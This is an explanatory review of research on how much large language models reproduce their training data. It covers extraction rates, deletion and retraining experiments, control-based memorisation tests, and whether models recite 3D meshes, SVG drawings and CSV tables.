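Extraction tests deliberately try to make a model reproduce its training data. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much models reproduce when nobody is trying to make them do so. They gave 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 harmless prompts across 15 writing tasks, such as stories, film reviews and tutorials. The companies had not published their training data, so the team searched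 for matches in 10 terabytes of web text instead. They calculated the share of each answer's characters that belonged to an exact match of at least 50 characters, discounting text that already appeared in the prompt.

This share averaged between 7 and 15 per cent, depending on the model. Explanatory writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing. Real conversations with somewhat older models gave similar rates. However, a 50-character match is only about a third as long as a typical 50-token match, and many of the matches were stock phrases. Only about 2.5 per cent of answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 per cent contained one of 1,000.

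People also reuse phrases, so the team ran the same search on human writing from after the models' training. The median person's writing had no overlap, but the average for film reviews was above 7 per cent because some reviewers had copied other people's reviews. The models' articles about news events from before their training cutoff had nearly twice as much overlap as their articles about later events, which suggests that memorisation accounts for a good part of the overlap. Code was prominent among the longest matches, although none of the tasks was specifically about programming. For example, Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on setting up a web server.

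The web collection ended in March 2022 and was only a substitute for the real training data, so the search could have missed many matches. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) avoided this problem in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* by searching the actual training corpora of three open-data models. The largest corpus, for Olmo 3 32B, has about 6 trillion tokens, and indexing it took at least 60,000 hours of processor time.

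In one study, language models were prompted with either ordinary sentences or 50-token prefixes from training documents. The longest match between an output and the training corpus averaged 25 to 32 tokens after a training prefix and 13 to 18 after an ordinary sentence. After training prefixes, 0.14 to 0.52 per cent of outputs were at least 50 tokens long and appeared in full in the corpus, compared with at most 0.03 per cent after ordinary sentences.

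When given no prompt, or only a common word such as "The", the models generally reproduced about as much training text as they did when given prefixes from the training data, and sometimes more. Most of this text was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the corpus. Few people use a model without a prompt, so this is limited evidence about everyday use, but it does suggest that models reproduce boilerplate very easily.

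### What the rate is a share of

Lemley and Cooper write that there is no single answer to how much memorisation occurs, partly because the tools for measuring it are imprecise. Another reason is that studies divide by different things. Carlini and Lee's team and Nasr and Carlini's team both tested GPT-J against The Pile, so it is possible to compare several rates for one model:

| What the rate is a share of | Rate |
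|---|---|
| Sequences drawn at random from The Pile | at least 1% |
| Sequences from a sample weighted towards duplicates, with a 50-token prefix | 33% |
| The same kind of sample, with a 450-token prefix | 65% |
| All tokens that the model wrote after short Wikipedia snippets | 0.22% |

The first figure is a cautious estimate. With random sequences and a very long prefix, GPT-J completed about 7 per cent, but GPT-2, which was not trained on The Pile, completed 2 per cent, so some of the sequences were predictable without memorisation. The weighted sample contains equal numbers of sequences from each band of duplication, from a few copies to hundreds. This works well for studying the effect of duplication, but the results are a poor guide to an average file, because most files have few copies.

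Selecting the outputs beforehand has a similar effect. In the GPT-2 experiment, 67 per cent of the candidates from the best combination were verbatim training text, but Nasr and Carlini estimate that everything the team confirmed amounted to only about 0.00001 per cent of GPT-2's training data. The first figure measures how well the ranking worked, while the second is low mostly because so few outputs had been checked.

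For source code, the result also depends on which part of a file the test uses. A study that takes the first 100 tokens of each file will often test only whether the model has memorised a common licence. A random position is more likely to test the code itself.

Counting files instead of passages can raise the rate further. Suppose a model can complete 1 per cent of 100-token passages, and a typical file has 20 of them. If the passages are independent and a file counts as memorised when any one of them matches, the rate for files is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. If every passage has to match, the rate is practically zero. Real passages are not independent, since a model that can complete one part of a file is more likely to complete the next, but a percentage of "memorised files" is still hard to interpret without the rule for counting them.

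## When does a matching output show that a file was in the training data?

Most of the studies so far start from a known corpus and measure how much of it a model reproduces. Someone who finds their own code in a model's output has to work out from the match whether the code was in the corpus. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, describes a typical case. An author gives a model the first half of an article, and the model produces the second half word for word. The author goes to court, and the developer hands over ten trillion tokens of training data. The author still needs a rule for what counts as a copy of the article, because a plain text search would miss one with a few altered words.

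### Removing a text and training again

Deleting a text and training the model again directly tests whether the model needed that text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues did this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), using models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and a corpus of 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document and recorded when greedy decoding produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 sequences. The team deleted these from the corpus, retrained the model from scratch and tested it on the deleted sequences.

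When they deleted only exact copies, the new model still completed 40 per cent of them. Stricter filters also removed any passage that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of the sequences:

| What the filter removed | Share of corpus removed | Deleted sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| Passages sharing 20 tokens in a row | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Passages sharing 10 tokens in a row | 1.6% | 2.6% |
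| Passages sharing 5 tokens in a row | 31% | 1.1% |

Longer sequences gave much the same result. With 50-token prefixes and suffixes, the new model completed 43 per cent of sequences after exact deletion and under 1 per cent after the 10-token filter. The team repeated the exact deletion run until they had five retrained models, each of which completed between 40 and 44 per cent of the shorter sequences. The models didn't all complete the same sequences, though, and only 23 per cent were completed by all five.

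Most of these completions can be explained by similar passages in the corpus or by simple patterns. Liu and colleagues picked six at random and found similar passages in the corpus for all six. One was the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which many web pages quote with small differences in punctuation or capitalisation. Another was an advertisement for an essay-writing service, which appears many times with different essay titles. The completions that remained after the strictest filter were mostly patterns, such as the alphabet or the ten times table. They found no case in which a model had composed something original that happened to match a deleted text.

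### Training on damaged copies

The same team then trained models to complete a text without ever giving them an intact copy. They chose texts too recent to be in the models' original training data, such as a Google blog post about its Willow quantum chip. Each of the main texts was about 250 tokens long. A program wrote 2,000 damaged versions of each, and the team fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on them. They counted a completion as successful if it was more than 90 per cent similar to the original.

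Most models failed to reproduce the text after training on overlapping 25-token chunks of it surrounded by random tokens. Only some succeeded with 100-token chunks, which are long enough to count as copies under most definitions. Replacing scattered tokens with random ones worked much better. Even the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, reproduced a social media post word for word after training on versions that kept only about half of its tokens. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case was also effective. "tHis Is a sTRIng" is easy for a person to read, but it shares almost no tokens with "This is a string", so a search for shared runs of tokens finds nothing.

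Nobody is likely to build a corpus like this by accident, but a dishonest developer could do it on purpose, for example to train a model on the answers to a public benchmark while truthfully reporting that the training data shares no run of tokens with the benchmark.

### What counts as a copy

Cooper and colleagues do not think these experiments make extraction unreliable as evidence. They object that some of the sequences Liu and colleagues treat as non-members are near-duplicates of training text. A model that still completes a passage of the Constitution after one exact copy is removed from its training data has memorised the passage from the other copies.

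That is convincing for the Sixth Amendment but less so for the essay advertisement. The search for similar passages allowed up to 19 edits in 50 tokens, and the other advertisements had different titles. The model had probably memorised the template and copied the new title from the prompt. Source code contains a lot of text like this, such as standard class definitions in which only the name changes. Calling every such passage a near-duplicate would make the term too broad.

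The damaged copies are a harder case for any fixed definition. If random tokens replace half of a text, the result differs from the original by about 25 edits in every 50 tokens. Under a tolerance of five edits, the original would count as a non-member, even though the developer plainly used it.

The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. The deletion experiment is mainly an argument against defining membership by shared runs of tokens, and the same paper reports the near-duplicates. An early draft in Liu's slides describes completion as strong evidence of membership in a looser sense. Both positions are compatible with the conclusion that a long, distinctive match is good evidence that the model was trained on the content of a text, but does not identify which copy was used. The owner of a repository may therefore be able to show that a model was trained on their code, but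 not that the model's developer took it from their repository.

### How a matched comparison works

To decide which matches are distinctive enough to count as evidence, Cooper and colleagues propose running the same test on text that the model cannot have memorised. They show why this is necessary using a method that Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024. It treats a text as memorised if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Using a slightly relaxed version on Meta's Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. Because the method also counts Brunson's remark as memorised, it cannot establish that the model memorised Gretzky's line,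 though the model may well have done so.

Their own procedure has four steps:

1. Choose controls. These are texts known to be absent from the training data, but otherwise selected in the same way as the text under test, the candidate. They should have the same source, format and length.
2. Score the candidate and the controls identically, with the same model, decoding settings and rule for choosing prompts. The score is usually the probability of the suffix given the prefix.
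3. Count how many of the N controls score at least as high as the candidate, and calculate the p-value:

   p = (1 + number of such controls) / (N + 1)

4. Claim memorisation only if p is at or below a false-positive rate chosen in advance.

This is called a conformal test. It uses only the ranking of the scores, so it needs no assumption about how they are distributed. Suppose there are 999 controls and the chosen false-positive rate is 1 per cent. If the candidate were really a non-member, selected just like the controls, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It would have a 10 in 1,000 chance of being in the top ten. The threshold is therefore the tenth-highest control score, and the candidate has to beat it:

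| Controls scoring at least as high as the candidate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | memorised |
| 4 | 0.5% | memorised |
| 9 | 1.0% | memorised |
| 10 | 1.1% | no claim |

A candidate that only ties with the tenth-highest control falls in the last row. With 999 controls, the p-value cannot be below 0.1 per cent, so a stronger claim needs more controls.

The 1 per cent false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of controls that a researcher might have drawn. For 95 per cent of sets of 999 independently drawn controls, the true rate would be between about 0.5 and 1.7 per cent. The rate also applies to each file separately, so a company that tests 5,000 files should expect about 50 false alarms even if none was in the training data. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent, the company could lower the false-positive rate for each file to 0.001 per cent,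 but it would need about 100,000 controls. The same problem affects other kinds of membership inference, which means estimating from a model's behaviour whether an item was in its training data.

### Results on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to Olmo 2 32B, whose public corpus allowed them to confirm which texts were members. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated between January 2021 and the model's cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from articles dated 2024. Each prompt was a 50-token prefix. With greedy decoding, the results were:

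| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages completed | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Floor as a share of the training rate | 24% | 5% |

The floor is an upper bound on the false-positive rate, calculated from the controls, and is slightly higher than the share of controls that the model completed. For the 50-token suffixes, the model completed only one control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff. The true rate is therefore even lower, and nearly all of the 0.74 per cent reflects memorisation. A study that used 10-token suffixes and no controls would have reported ten times as much "extraction", without showing how much of it was ordinary prediction.

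The difference between short and long suffixes is clearer when the score is a probability instead of an exact match. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95 to pass, because the model could predict so many short suffixes in the control passages. A 50-token suffix needed only about 0.000009. After subtracting the expected false positives, the test found memorisation in 1.06 per cent of the training passages with short suffixes and 2.64 per cent with long ones, even though long suffixes produced fewer exact matches.

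Controls also help when comparing models of different sizes. Larger models predict all text better, so they would complete more training passages even if they had memorised no more of them. Setting each model's threshold from its own scores on the controls largely removes this advantage. In a version of the test with a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent, the share of passages classed as memorised still rose with model size, from 7.6 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 to 9.1 per cent for the 13-billion model and 11.4 per cent for the 32-billion model.

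Controls with recent dates can still include text the model saw in training. In a detailed check, 12 of the 5,000 controls turned out to contain older text. Removing them raised the measured memorisation from 0.44 to 3.06 per cent at the strictest setting, where a candidate has to beat every control. This kind of contamination makes the test miss memorisation but does not lead to false claims of it. Poorly matched controls are a more serious problem because, if they are harder to predict than the candidate, the threshold will be too low and the test can report memorisation that did not happen.

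### Memorised text that nobody could extract

A single book has no population of similar books to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues used a simpler comparison. They paired each of four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a later book by the same author, such as *The Da Vinci Code* with Dan Brown's 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. They removed quotations from older works, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in the later book paired with *The Hunger Games*. They then scored every overlapping 50-token passage in both books and set the threshold at the highest score in the later book, rounded up to a power of ten.

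| Book | Threshold | Share of book above threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | almost none |

A threshold of 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token passage corresponds to an average probability of about 0.38 per token. Apart from the quotations, no 50-token passage in Brown's new novel had a probability above this threshold. The comparison has no guaranteed false-positive rate, and the threshold depends on one passage in one control book, so a different novel might have given a higher one. However, the last column shows that most of the text identified as memorised would still exceed a threshold 100,000 times higher.

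Much of this text would never appear in practice. Less than a fifth of the memorised part of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage:

| *The Da Vinci Code*, Llama 3.1 70B | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 68.5% | 51.5% |
| Extractable within 100,000 attempts | 12.3% | 18.7% |

The method for counting near-copies gives a lower bound and misses many with very low probabilities, which is the only reason allowing edits seems to reduce the amount memorised. The extractable share also depends on the search method. The beam search described earlier, which uses much less compute, recovered exact passages, covering 1.8 per cent of the book, that 100,000 random attempts would probably have missed.

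The amount of extractable text is the right measure of the risk of accidental copying, because ordinary users can encounter only that text. All of the memorised text can be evidence that the book was in the training data. A passage counts as extractable here if its probability is at least 0.00003, which is about 30 quadrillion times the threshold from the control book. Luck can't plausibly explain a difference that large, which answers the objection that a model picking tokens at random will eventually write anything.

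Failing the test, however, is no evidence that a text was absent from the training data. *Killer Instinct* was in the training data, yet only one of its passages passed. All 5,000 of the older Wikipedia passages were in Olmo 2's corpus, and fewer than 3 per cent passed at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The test limits false positives but not how much memorisation it misses, so a developer cannot use a negative result to show that it never trained on someone's code.

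### Applying the test to code and structured files

Cooper and colleagues tested only prose, so this paragraph extrapolates from their method to code. The natural controls for a source file are files in the same programming language written after the model's training cutoff. They should be similar in length and type of project, and come from different repositories, because files from one project tend to resemble each other. Each file contains many overlapping passages, and one of them may score highly by chance, so a fair test could score every file, including the controls, by its highest-scoring passage and then rank the files.

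New files often begin with the same licence text as old ones, and a model may give that text a probability close to 1. If just ten of 999 control files contain such a passage, the threshold is also close to 1, and almost no candidate can pass, however distinctive its code. Removing boilerplate such as licence headers, import lists and automatically generated code from both groups before scoring would solve much of this problem.

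Old code in new repositories is harder to spot. So many files on GitHub are copies that a repository's date is a poor guide to the age of its contents. A careless sample of 5,000 new files could easily contain hundreds of contaminated controls, compared with 12 in the Wikipedia sample. Researchers would have to search for each control in an archive from before the cutoff and discard any that had an exact match or near-duplicate there. The full corpus of The Stack v3 would be a reasonable starting point for models whose training data ends by August 2025.

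Programmers now produce much of their code with language models, and a model is likely to give a high probability to text that it or a similar model wrote. An AI-written file can therefore be a poor match for code that a person wrote in 2015, even if it is a non-member. Including many of these files would raise the threshold and hide memorisation, as contamination does.

Recent controls can also make the threshold too low. New code uses libraries and functions that did not exist at the cutoff, so it may be harder for a model to predict than equally ordinary code from the training period. Ordinary old files could then pass the test even if the model never trained on them. This is the more serious error for anyone accusing a developer of using their code, and the best protection is to find controls from the same period as the files being tested. Researchers studying an open-data model can look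 for old files that are missing from the corpus. If the model is closed, a company could use code it wrote in the same years but never published, as long as the style is similar.

With a 3D mesh, the test should cover vertex lines, since face lines that count upwards would score highly in both groups. A 50-token suffix contains about four vertices, or twelve coordinates. If each coordinate had three random decimal places, the chance of guessing them all would be 1 in 10³⁶. Real points lie close to their neighbours, so a good model would do far better, but it should still have almost no chance of guessing four vertices of an unfamiliar scan exactly. Even a probability of 0.001 for the exact suffix would therefore be strong evidence of memorisation.

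However, clean controls for meshes would be hard to find. The Utah teapot, a standard test object in computer graphics, exists in many versions. A new repository might contain a version with rounded coordinates that a search for near-duplicates would miss, even though a model that had memorised the original could predict most of its digits. Researchers would have to compare the shapes as well as the text to exclude such a control.

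## Why can a model write a 3D mesh, a drawing or a data table without fine-tuning?

Wang and colleagues observed that ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct could write OBJ files, but they support this with a single figure showing a few shapes and shortened excerpts of the text. In the caption, they call the quality and complexity of the meshes "often unsatisfactory". They give no success rate and mention no search for matching files, so their GitHub explanation is a guess.

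The team then fine-tuned the Llama model on about 31,000 meshes, each with at most 500 faces, from Objaverse, a public collection of 3D objects. The fine-tuned model wrote more detailed shapes, which the team judged to be about as good as those from MeshXL, a model trained only on meshes. The team based this judgement on pictures of examples, not on a measured score. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on a test of school mathematics from 77 to 62 per cent.

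In *MeshLLM*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2025) cut meshes into more than 1.5 million parts, some of them from files on GitHub. In one task, their model received a list of vertices and had to supply the faces. It outperformed LLaMA-Mesh at writing and describing shapes. The original chat models could already write the syntax, so they probably lacked knowledge of geometry.

### Recall, templates and calculation

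An ordinary language model could produce a valid mesh by reproducing a memorised file, putting different numbers into a memorised template (such as the face list of a box), or calculating new coordinates in a format it has learned.

For a cube, a reader can rarely tell from the output which of these happened. A cube's eight vertices follow from its definition, because each corner has the value 0 or 1 for x, y and z: 0 0 0, 0 0 1, 0 1 0 and so on up to 1 1 1. The only arbitrary choices are the order of the lines and the starting corner of each face. These choices allow the roughly 100 billion different files mentioned earlier, or about 37 bits of information, where one bit is the result of a fair coin toss. Most people list the corners in some regular order, so the real figure is lower.

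Suppose a 3D scan of a statue has 500 vertices and gives each coordinate to six digits. The vertex list then contains 500 × 3 × 6 = 9,000 digits. A random digit carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so the list holds up to about 30,000 bits. Some digits are predictable because neighbouring points lie close together. But even if a model could predict the first three digits of every coordinate, 4,500 digits of fine detail and measurement noise would remain, and the chance of guessing them all would be one in 10⁴⁵⁰⁰. A model that wrote this file exactly, without having it in the prompt, must have memorised it or a copy of it.

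Long decimals in a mesh are evidence of memorisation only if no short rule could generate them. A regular icosahedron, the solid with 20 triangular faces, can have coordinates of 0.525731 and 0.850651, which look arbitrary but follow from the golden ratio. A sphere with 500 vertices contains hundreds of such numbers, all of which come from sines and cosines.

Calculation is also error-prone, since the model has to write every number and every face correctly. In a closed mesh, each edge belongs to exactly two faces, so one wrong vertex number can leave a hole. If a model got each face right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would write a 12-triangle cube without error 89 per cent of the time, but a 500-face mesh only 0.7 per cent of the time. This would explain why the shapes in Wang and colleagues' figure were simple and flawed. A model can also make mistakes when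 it recites a file, so the flaws don't rule out recall, but calculation in a learned format seems more likely.

### Signs of a recalled file

Apart from the coordinates, the best sign of recall is the order of the vertices. There are about 10¹¹³⁴ ways to order 500 vertices, and the order the scanner or export program used cannot be worked out from the finished shape. If a model's output follows the published order throughout, coincidence is not a realistic explanation, unless the order follows a simple rule such as lowest point first.

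The number of decimal places is much weaker evidence, because many export programs print six by default. Rounding errors are more informative. Some older versions of Blender, a free 3D modelling program, exported their standard cube with one corner at 0.999999 1.000000 1.000001. Nothing in the definition of a cube produces those numbers, so a model that writes them has almost certainly memorised them from a Blender export. They can't be traced to a particular file, because so many people have published the same cube.

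Export programs often begin a file with a comment that gives their name and version. A language model that writes such a header has reproduced a template, but the geometry below it may still be new. A comment with a person's name, a date or an unusual object name is better evidence that the model memorised a particular file.

Fine-tuning can remove all these signs. Wang and colleagues sorted the vertices of each training mesh by position, sorted the faces by vertex number, and rounded every coordinate to a whole number between 0 and 64. Their model could therefore reproduce the shape of a training mesh without matching any line of the published file. A researcher could detect this only by preparing the published meshes in the same way, or by comparing the shapes instead of the text.

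### Pelicans on bicycles

Drawings are better evidence of calculation than meshes, because people have tested models on scenes for which a file is unlikely to exist. In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) asked 16 models for an SVG drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. He chose the subject partly because he was fairly sure that no such file existed yet for the models to have trained on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew two circles joined by a triangle, with a grey oval for the bird's body and a beak that looked like a banana.

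The prompt later became so well known that AI companies had a reason to train their models on it. Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, looked for signs of such training with 48 prompts that paired each of eight animals with each of six vehicles. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, drew each scene three times, producing 1,008 drawings. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

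The pelican on a bicycle came 42nd out of 48. It may simply be hard to draw, so Castillo also fitted a regression that allowed for difficulty. In simplified form, it was:

score = model + scene + extra for pelicans + extra for bicycles + extra for a pelican on a bicycle

The "model" term reflects how well a model draws in general, and the "scene" term reflects how hard each of the 48 combinations is. Each model has its own three extras, measured relative to the average model. If one company had trained on the famous prompt, its model should have positive extras.

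| Extra score for | Results across the seven models | Significant at the 5 per cent level |
|---|---|---|
| Pelicans on any vehicle | −0.11 to +0.14 | none |
| Any animal on a bicycle | −0.18 to +0.27 | one, Gemini 3.5 Flash (p = 0.022) |
| A pelican on a bicycle | +0.35 at most | none |

With 21 tests at the 5 per cent level, chance alone would produce about one significant result, and there was one. But the margins of error averaged about 0.6 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also can't detect special training that all seven companies did to a similar extent, because the "scene" term would absorb it. The low overall rank of the pelican on a bicycle makes such training unlikely.

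Castillo also checked whether the pictures looked like copies of one scene. The pelican on a bicycle was the only combination in which every drawing (21 of 21) faced right, but 81 per cent of all bicycle drawings and 78 per cent of all pelican drawings did too. Photographs of bicycles usually show the side with the chain, which makes the bicycle face right, so the models have probably learned a common convention. The background details were no more uniform than in other scenes; every flamingo on a boat, for example, had a sun.

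The experiment compared ratings and scenery, not SVG text, so a model could still have reproduced memorised fragments, such as the code for a bicycle frame. But recall of whole drawings is not a plausible explanation for the results in general. The models drew otters on planes and whales on unicycles, and Castillo had to request a replacement for a missing or invalid file only 11 times. *LLM SVG Generation Benchmark* (Willison, 2025) describes a similar collection by Tom Gally, in which nine models drew 30 scenes such as a starfish driving a bulldozer.

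A model still has to know the format. Willison reports in *Pelican on a Bike* that when someone asked for the same scene in POV-Ray, a language for describing 3D scenes, most of the models produced scripts that failed to parse. Willison presumes that the training data contains fewer examples of POV-Ray than of SVG, but nobody has checked. The greater difficulty of laying out a 3D scene is an unlikely explanation, because layout mistakes don't normally stop a script from parsing.

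### Data tables that models can recite

The clearest published cases of models reproducing structured files from memory involve data tables. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on well-known tables in CSV format, where each line is a row and commas separate the values. In the header test, they gave the model the first few rows and asked for the next ones. In the row-completion test, they did the same from a random position in the file. In a third test, they gave the model a row with one distinctive value missing, such as a name or a number with several decimal places, and asked for that value.

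GPT-4 passed the header test on all six of the tables that had been public before 2021, but its results on the other tests varied widely:

| Table | Rows completed exactly | Distinctive values completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic passengers | 222 of 250 | 236 of 250 |
| Iris flowers | 125 of 136 | not tested |
| Wine | 84 of 164 | 131 of 178 |
| Diabetes patients | 79 of 250 | 243 of 250 |
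| Adult (incomes from a US census) | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| California housing | 0 of 250 | 1 of 250 |

A model can therefore recite the opening of a file without having memorised the rest. Bordt and colleagues point out that the first rows of these tables often appear in computational notebooks. StarCoder2's developers deliberately added sample rows from Kaggle tables to the notebooks in their training data. A model could easily memorise the first few vertices of a mesh in the same way if tutorials print them.

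The diabetes results are the closest parallel to a scanned mesh, because the missing value was a number with three decimal places. GPT-4 supplied that number 97 per cent of the time when given the rest of the row, but completed only 32 per cent of rows when given just the preceding rows. Whether a model reproduces memorised data can therefore depend heavily on the prompt.

As a control, the team used five tables that were too new or too restricted to have been freely available online before 2022. GPT-4 completed 2 of 250 rows of a table of credit records and no rows of the other four. In a separate run with 25 rows of the credit table, the only row GPT-4 completed consisted entirely of the number −9, as many rows in that table do. The team also changed individual digits in the older tables and reformatted the data, which had little effect on the prediction task. These changes lowered the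 models' accuracy by an average of six percentage points on the memorised tables but did not affect it on the new ones.

Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) distinguish knowing facts about a table, such as its column names, from learning its statistical patterns and from memorising its entries. Other researchers have sometimes blurred these distinctions. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025), for example, treats GPT-4o's output for a table of heart patients as a sign of memorisation, because the model reproduced the column names and wrote realistic rows. The output, as described there, is good evidence that the model was familiar with the table's template, but weak evidence that it had memorised any patient's data, because the realistic rows may not have come from the table.

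GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are out of date. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests on newer models whose weights are public. Qwen-32B completed 182 of 250 Iris rows, but Llama-8B completed only 5. None of the six models in this comparison completed more than 12 of 250 Titanic rows, and none completed any row of the Adult table. Iris is a weak test of memorisation because it is small and many of its rows are nearly identical.

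The same team then gave the models multiple-choice questions with five options, where they had to identify either hidden values or the genuine row. Most of the models did better than random guessing on the Titanic, Adult and Iris tables and on a table of credit-card customers, but none did on the other four tables. The team calls better-than-random results contamination, meaning that the model had some usable prior knowledge of the data.

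That is a much lower standard than memorisation. A model might pick a sensible fare for a first-class passenger without having seen the passenger list. The models also did fairly well on a scrambled version of the Titanic table, in which the team had drawn each column's values independently, and recall of real rows can't explain that. Their scores fell when the team disguised the column names and values, but this would have removed general clues as well as cues to specific memories.

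Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, withheld every row of one class from a table, such as one species of iris, and gave Claude Opus 4.6 the remaining rows with their labels. They then asked it to classify the withheld rows. Standard statistical methods always score zero on this test because they can only choose among the classes they have been given. Claude identified the missing class almost perfectly for Iris and for a table of breast tumours, and often for two other tables.

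Garnelo and Czarnecki call this direct evidence of memorisation. It does suggest that the model recognised the tables, but the test concerns labels, not the text of the rows. The labels were whole numbers, so the model might also have inferred that rows unlike any in the prompt belonged to a class with an unused number. This would be easiest in tables with clearly separate classes, such as Iris.

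Different tests can also give very different results for the same data. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) cites memorisation rates of 80.76 per cent for GPT-4 and 12.9 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B on MovieLens-1M, a public dataset of film ratings. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) reports at most 0.22 per cent for three other models. In that test, a model received all but the last film in a user's history and had to name the missing one. The results come from different models as well as different tasks, and a user's viewing history is unlikely to appear anywhere outside the dataset.

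### Writing a shape as code

Current models seldom need to write a large mesh number by number, because they can write a short program that generates it. In OpenSCAD, the language for solid objects mentioned earlier, one line describes a cylinder with 64 sides:

```
cylinder(h=10, r=2, $fn=64);
```

The equivalent OBJ file needs 128 "v" lines, with coordinates such as 1.990369, and dozens of "f" lines. To write it directly, the model would have to work out 64 sines and cosines and keep track of every vertex number. If the model writes OpenSCAD code instead, ordinary software does the calculations and numbers the vertices.

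*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools that write meshes directly, including LLaMA-Mesh, gave results unsuitable for engineering simulations, even for a cylinder or a stepped shaft. Such simulations need exact, closed surfaces. In the paper's benchmark, models instead write code that builds parts from basic solids. The best model completed 91.4 per cent of the tasks with rigid bodies, but those tasks mainly test whether the model can set up a simulation. Tasks that required exact 3D parts were considerably harder.

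*P3D-Bench* (2026) compares several ways of describing a shape in code. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored poorly on surface structure and on separate parts when it used Three.js, a graphics library for web pages. Three.js builds surfaces from triangles and does not guarantee that the surfaces are closed, whereas computer-aided design (CAD) programs work with solids. Part of the advantage of CAD code therefore comes from the software that runs it.

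*3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to write scripts for Blender 5.0. Most failures occurred because the scripts did not match Blender's programming interface. That interface changes between versions, so the models may have learned outdated commands from older public code. Scripts that did run often left parts of an object floating in the air. Giving the models error messages and letting them try again improved the results.

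Recall is harder to detect when a chat product can run programs, because an OBJ file with thousands of precise coordinates may come from a few lines of Python. Anyone testing a model for memorised meshes should therefore turn such tools off.

### Do models recite famous meshes?

No published study appears to have tested whether language models can recite famous meshes such as the Utah teapot or the Stanford bunny. The nearest evidence concerns systems built to generate 3D shapes. *Generating Digital Models Using Text-to-3D and Image-to-3D Prompts* (2025) reports that one such service, Meshy, produced teapots of a different design when given the prompt "Utah teapot". This was one prompt to one product, so it is very limited evidence even about shape generators.

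*Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (Pu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) systematically studied shape generators. These were diffusion models, which produce a shape by gradually removing random noise, not language models. The study measured the distance from each generated shape to the most similar training shape, then did the same for real shapes kept out of training. If the generated shapes are usually closer to the training data than the held-out shapes are, the model has memorised some of that data. The distance measure compares silhouettes from ten viewpoints, so renumbering the vertices or rounding the coordinates makes almost no difference.

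The team expressed the result as a score that is negative when the generated shapes are closer to the training data. For chairs, the scores ranged from −7.0, for an older model that produced near-exact copies, to +9.3. Recent models trained on large collections mostly scored near zero when compared with their full training data. In the Trellis family, the score fell from −0.7 for the smallest model to −2.2 for the largest, which suggests that larger models memorise somewhat more. The team's own experiments confirmed this, and showed that more training data and randomly rotated shapes both reduced memorisation.

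Wang and colleagues also rotated their meshes, using four orientations, to avoid overfitting. But they trained on each rotated mesh about eight times, and repetition generally encourages memorisation, so LLaMA-Mesh may have memorised some of its 31,000 meshes. Wang and colleagues showed that it writes varied shapes for the same prompt, but these could be copied from different training meshes.

For ordinary language models, a fairly simple experiment could answer the question:

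1. Choose several famous scans whose text is public. The bust of Nefertiti is a good candidate, since *Nuvo* (2023) gives its source as a GitHub repository of common 3D test models. Scans are better than the teapot, whose symmetry makes many of its coordinates predictable.
2. Make a control version of each scan by rotating it through an odd angle about two axes and exporting it with the same number of digits. This keeps the shape and the vertex order but changes almost every digit.
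3. Give the model 50 consecutive vertices from a random position in each version, and measure the probability that it assigns to the next four. For a closed model, count how many of the final digits it gets right.
4. Do the same with new scans that the model can't have seen, again in original and rotated versions.

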